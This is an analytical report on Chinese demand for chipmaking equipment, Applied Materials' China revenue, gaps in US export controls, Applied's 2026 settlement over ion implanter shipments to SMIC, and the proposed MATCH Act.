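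The factories did fill up. SMIC's utilization averaged 93.5 percent in 2025, 8 points higher than in 2024, and reached 95.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Its capacity had also grown by a third since late 2023, so the amount in use had risen by roughly 65 percent. Its 8-inch lines, which make only older chips, were running above their rated capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC and Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, both reported record revenue. SMIC's profit rose 262 percent and Hua Hong's rose 386 percent, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

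There is less evidence on chip prices. SMIC's average price per wafer rose slightly in the fourth quarter of 2025, which doesn't suggest a glut, but a change in product mix can move that average. Depreciation on new equipment lowered its gross margin to 19.2 percent that quarter, even though its factories were nearly full.

Zhao attributed much of SMIC's growth in 2025 to Chinese chip designers taking business from foreign suppliers and having their chips made in China. That supports Applied's argument about self-sufficiency, but there could still be a surplus elsewhere, because a wafer order that moves to Shanghai may idle a factory in another country. SMIC and Hua Hong both credited AI for the record quarter in 2026, and a chipmaker ordering machines in 2023 could not have counted on that. Both are also large, established companies, so their results reveal little about the many newer chipmakers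 whose poor yields were central to Applied's case.

### Did other toolmakers see the same surge?

Applied's competitors also came to depend heavily on China. The table compares their China revenue shares in autumn 2023 and mid-2024, using figures from *China, the vulnerable?*, All About Industries and the companies' results. The quarters don't match exactly, and companies may define China revenue differently.

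| Company | Autumn 2023 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 44% | 32% |
| Lam Research | 48% | 39% |
| ASML | 46% | 49% |
| Tokyo Electron | – | 49.9% |

Chinese factories were buying every major type of equipment, as they would if they were building complete production lines. Applied's products or its DRAM shipments can't be the main cause of a surge this broad.

The companies' China shares peaked at different times, however. *Lam Research signals declining Chinese revenue* (Hsiao, 2024) reports that Lam's share was 48 percent in the September 2023 quarter, 40 percent in the next quarter, and 37 percent a year after the peak. Applied's share stayed above 42 percent until April 2024, and ASML's and Tokyo Electron's were still near half when Applied's had fallen to 32 percent. If a single deadline had driven the buying, the peaks should have been closer together, but the comparison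 is only suggestive because delivery times vary so much between types of machine.

Lam's China share fell for much the same reason as Applied's. Its China revenue in the September 2024 quarter was $1,542 million, only 9 percent lower than a year earlier, while its Taiwan revenue had grown from $243 million to $625 million. Like Applied, Lam told investors to expect China's share to "normalize" at around 30 percent.

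## What the export controls left open

Members of Congress took China's equipment purchases as evidence that the export controls had loopholes. People use "loophole" for three things. A deliberate exemption is a sale that regulators chose to allow. An unintended gap is a legal sale that defeats the purpose of a rule, such as a machine sold to an unlisted factory that makes chips for a blacklisted company. A violation is a shipment that needed a license and didn't have one.

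| Alleged loophole | Kind | Evidence on Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Mature-node tools | Deliberate exemption | Most of its China business, by management's description |
| Node-agnostic tools for unlisted factories | Exemption, but a gap if the buyer misuses the machine | It sells many such tools |
| New or affiliated factories | Mostly unintended gap | It supplied several before BIS listed them |
| Licenses for SMIC | Deliberate policy | It requested hundreds |
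| Looser Dutch and Japanese rules | Gap between governments | They help its competitors |
| Ion implanters sent through South Korea | Violation | It admitted the conduct |

### The House study of October 2025

The best data on these sales come from an 11-month investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published its findings in October 2025. Applied and the other four toolmakers gave the committee sales figures for fiscal 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Their combined revenue from China in 2024 was $38 billion, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. Chinese state-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the $38 billion.

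The committee put China's share of Applied's 2024 revenue at 36 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Applied reported 37 percent. The committee counted sales to chip factories, so it may have left out display equipment.

Some toolmakers, which the committee did not name, said the surge came from Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022, which they shipped because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023. Applied's figures fit this explanation, because its China revenue jumped while its Taiwan revenue fell sharply. If Applied was one of these companies, some of its 2023 sales came from orders placed before the October 2022 controls or soon after.

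The committee made no accusation of illegality, but it said its investigation "did not seek, address, or focus on any potential illegal activity." ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* went further than the committee and reported that Chinese companies had bought the equipment "without breaking the law."

The study's most striking figures concern "restricted entities," the committee's term for Chinese companies on any of three US government lists, and their known affiliates. The lists are the BIS Entity List, which triggers license requirements; a Treasury list, which bars certain investments; and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Selling to a restricted entity can therefore be legal, sometimes without a license.

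The committee reported that entities restricted at the time of sale accounted for an average of about 2 percent of Applied's worldwide revenue from roughly 2022 to early 2025, compared with 1 percent for KLA and nearly 4 percent for Lam. According to the study's notes, however, Applied's figure covers companies that were on the lists in November 2024, regardless of when the sale took place, and excludes their affiliates. It may therefore include sales to companies that were not yet restricted, and it omits every company that BIS added in December 2024.

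Two percent of Applied's revenue is a little over $500 million a year. Its China revenue was $7.2 billion in fiscal 2023 and $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024, so the great majority came from companies that were not on the November 2024 lists. The committee also found that companies restricted by February 2025 had supplied 45 percent of the other four toolmakers' China revenue from 2022 to 2024. That figure excludes Applied because its data were not comparable.

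### Machines that BIS chose not to control

BIS deliberately left mature-node tools out of its countrywide controls, which cover more than three dozen types of equipment that factories need only for advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP objects that this has let China gain market share in older chips, which the US military also uses. Better enforcement of the existing rules would not settle this disagreement, because the objection is to the policy itself.

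Node-agnostic tools, which need a license only for certain buyers, are a harder case. The committee's main example is ASML's NXT:1980i, a lithography machine that is useful for 28-nanometer chips but can also help make 7-nanometer ones. After the Dutch government restricted newer models in late 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled in a year. The committee said buyers "could be diverting" these machines to advanced production, but it did not document a case of this happening.

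The same concern applies to Applied's deposition and etching equipment. A factory that uses older lithography machines to make very fine features has to repeat the patterning, which takes more deposition and etching steps. ASML told the committee that Chinese factories could reach 3 to 5 nanometers with its older machines only if they also used advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that too few of the chips would probably work to justify the cost.

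The factory-based control also covers unlisted buyers, but it depends on what the supplier knows. A customer can lie about its plans or move the machine after installation. The committee recommended location tracking and regular factory inspections by toolmakers, which would address diversion without banning the sale.

### Factories that were not yet on the list

The clearest unintended gap involves SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers that BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, all three were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers, including Applied, between 2022 and 2024. Two months before the listing, the committee's leaders warned the Commerce Department that the three appeared to belong to a secret network of factories working for Huawei, which has been under broad US export controls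 for years.

The committee did not publish Applied's sales to these companies, and the 2 percent figure excludes them. Lam's sales show how quickly business can move to unlisted buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee concluded that Lam "may have" shifted sales to substitutes but did not accuse the company of breaking the law.

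In October 2025, CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was on the Defense Department's list but not the Entity List. The committee said BIS knew of most other Chinese companies making advanced chips and had put them on the Entity List. Four of the five toolmakers counted CXMT as a top customer. All five, including Applied, also sold to Changxin Jidian, a CXMT affiliate that was on none of the lists. The two companies have the same ultimate owner and, according to the committee, support each other's work.

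Applied did not name the buyers of the extra DRAM equipment it shipped in 2023 and 2024, but CXMT or its affiliate is an obvious candidate to have bought some of it. The sales could have been legal whoever the buyers were, because Applied said the equipment was for trailing-edge DRAM.

There is firmer evidence that Applied sold to affiliates of SMIC. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, Applied continued through 2023 to supply some affiliates that were not on the Entity List. BIS did not charge those sales as violations in that order.

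### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extends an Entity List company's restrictions to any company it owns at least 50 percent of. Applied estimated in October 2025 that the rule would reduce its revenue by about $110 million in the quarter then ending and $600 million in fiscal 2026. The $600 million was about 7 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue from China, or 2 percent of its total revenue that year.

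The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the White House suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as one of several concessions in trade talks with China, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Because the rule applied for only the first two weeks of Applied's fiscal 2026, most of the predicted loss should not have occurred. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

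Even if it were in force, the rule would not cover some of the committee's main examples. It extends a listed company's restrictions to the companies it owns, so it would not cover Changxin Jidian through CXMT if CXMT is not listed. SwaySure and Pengxinxu both belong to a Shenzhen city government investment company, but listing one would not automatically restrict the other. Chinese companies can also cooperate without owning each other's shares.

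### Licenses for SMIC

Under the licensing policy that came with SMIC's December 2020 listing, BIS presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometers or below, and judged other applications case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained license data from two unnamed toolmakers.

| Applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates | Toolmaker A | Toolmaker B |
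|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 57 percent of the 262 applications and denied 10 percent. These approvals were a policy choice, and the committee thought it very likely that none of the equipment was for advanced chips. According to BIS, Applied requested hundreds of licenses for SMIC between the listing and 2023, but the agency did not say how many it granted.

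### Looser rules for Dutch and Japanese suppliers

In December 2024, BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to foreign-made equipment, but it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Both have their own controls, which cover fewer sales to listed Chinese companies than the US controls do.

ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to restricted entities in 2024 and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The three US toolmakers together sold $786 million. The committee said the US companies' sales to such entities had fallen 56 percent since 2022, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

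The US trend is less certain than that comparison suggests. According to one of the committee's notes, US sales to entities restricted at the time of sale grew 16 percent over the two years, and the US total probably includes Applied's incompatible data. The difference in 2024 is still large. It put Applied at a disadvantage to Tokyo Electron, a direct competitor, so it cannot explain why Applied's China revenue rose.

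### Applied's illegal shipments to SMIC

In February 2026, Applied settled charges that it had committed 56 export-control violations by shipping ion implanters to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. Applied builds the machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts.

According to BIS, Applied began planning in spring 2020 to finish some of these machines in South Korea, expecting new restrictions on some Chinese customers. On September 25, BIS informed the company that it needed a license to send SMIC this kind of equipment. The next day, a manager at the subsidiary that makes the machines told employees, "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea."

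Under the new process, workers in Massachusetts partly built the equipment and sent it to Applied's Korean subsidiary with the remaining parts. The subsidiary completed and tested it, then shipped it to SMIC without a license. BIS counted 54 shipments, worth about $118 million, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each. Applied was also seeking licenses to ship from Massachusetts, but it feared losing business to foreign competitors if BIS delayed or refused them.

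Applied had believed shipments from South Korea did not need a license. Supply Chain Dive reported that BIS disagreed because production had begun in the United States and Applied had exported the other parts only to complete SMIC's equipment. Applied admitted the conduct.

BIS fined the company $252 million, twice the value of the equipment and the most the law allowed. Applied also agreed to audits and annual certifications, and the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work there. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without taking action, according to TrendForce.

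The illegal sales cannot explain the surge in Applied's China revenue. The last completed shipment was in June 2022, more than a year before the peak, and the 56 transactions together equaled about 4 percent of Applied's China revenue for the October 2023 quarter.

### The case for wider controls

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended replacing much of the buyer-based system with countrywide bans. BIS would deny export licenses by default for any tool that can process 300-millimeter wafers, which factories use for most chips of about 90 nanometers and below. The only exceptions would be where a Chinese company already made a substantial quantity of a comparable tool. This would greatly reduce Applied's mature-node business in China, although factories using smaller wafers could still buy some equipment.

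The committee's strongest argument concerns AI chips. SMIC makes processors for Huawei, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which CXMT plans to produce in volume. Machines sold for older logic or DRAM could help make both the processors and the memory if they aren't tied to a particular node. Banning an entire type of machine would stop unlisted buyers from ordering it too.

The committee's production figures suggest that the existing controls were already having an effect. A US government estimate put Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, while American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output much higher, at about 800,000 of its best chips, but expected it to fall to around 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce.

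These numbers are good evidence for restricting equipment that can make high-bandwidth memory, but much weaker evidence for restricting a factory that makes 90-nanometer chips for cars. The committee's reason for covering both is that the same machines can serve either purpose and BIS cannot reliably track where they go. The case for a broad ban therefore depends on how much equipment is diverted, which the committee did not measure.

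Witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025 pointed to weak allied controls, poor enforcement and staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). More inspectors would help with enforcement and staffing whether or not Congress widened the controls.

### Three objections

Foreign competitors could take the sales that Applied gave up. The figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron make this a serious objection to any new rule that binds only US companies. The committee proposes persuading the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same controls, and using the foreign direct product rule if they refuse. It argues that almost every complex chipmaking machine contains a chip made with US technology, which would give Washington jurisdiction. This approach answers the commercial objection but risks a dispute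 with the allies whose help the US needs to make the controls work.

Lost sales could also leave toolmakers with less money for research. Applied spent about $2.8 billion, 11 percent of its revenue, on research and development in fiscal 2022. The committee replied that if factories could not expand in China, chipmakers would build them elsewhere and buy the equipment there. It quoted ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said excluding China from growth might cause a "temporary hiccup," and KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, who also expected investment to move.

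Both men were speaking in autumn 2022, before China became nearly half of some toolmakers' business. Their argument is also weaker for factories that exist because of Chinese subsidies, which other countries might not replace. But Applied could absorb the loss more easily in 2026 than at the peak. Its revenue outside China was $6.6 billion in the July 2026 quarter, almost as much as its total revenue in the January 2024 quarter.

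The objection that wider controls would make China replace US tools sooner is harder to judge. ASML has made this argument against new legislation, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The committee responded that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and that its toolmakers might not be able to absorb more state money. It also argued that narrow controls let these toolmakers replace foreign machines one type at a time, while a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once, without imported components and with fewer working factories to test their products in.

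The committee based its claims about money and testing on a 2021 study by Will Hunt, Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study predates the October 2022 controls and the Big Fund's third round. The committee also reported that SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker linked to Huawei, had recently raised $2.8 billion, which suggests that Chinese toolmakers could still find uses for new capital. A broad ban would probably slow China's chip production at first while giving every remaining factory a stronger reason to buy Chinese equipment. It is uncertain which effect would matter more after several years.

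### The MATCH Act

Congress took up part of the committee's program in April 2026 with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The original bill would have banned exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and restricted five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

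The Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on exports by those countries' companies. The bill would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

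The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), from the same month, would give allies 240 days to act, extendable by up to 60, and would expire after five years. Officials would identify "chokepoint" machines partly by whether China already made comparable ones in high volume. Comprehensive restrictions would apply only to factories involved in advanced chip production.

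That is much narrower than a ban on all 300-millimeter equipment. Under the House text, Applied could still sell to a Chinese factory that made only mature-node chips, unless the machine was on the chokepoint list. Both versions acknowledge that Chinese buyers might use an extension to stockpile equipment.

In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By early December, they were trying to include the MATCH Act in the final version before the holiday recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch government called the act unacceptable overreach, and the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on controls through consultation. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's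 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Applied could lose sales too, but the act would also restrict Tokyo Electron, its direct competitor.
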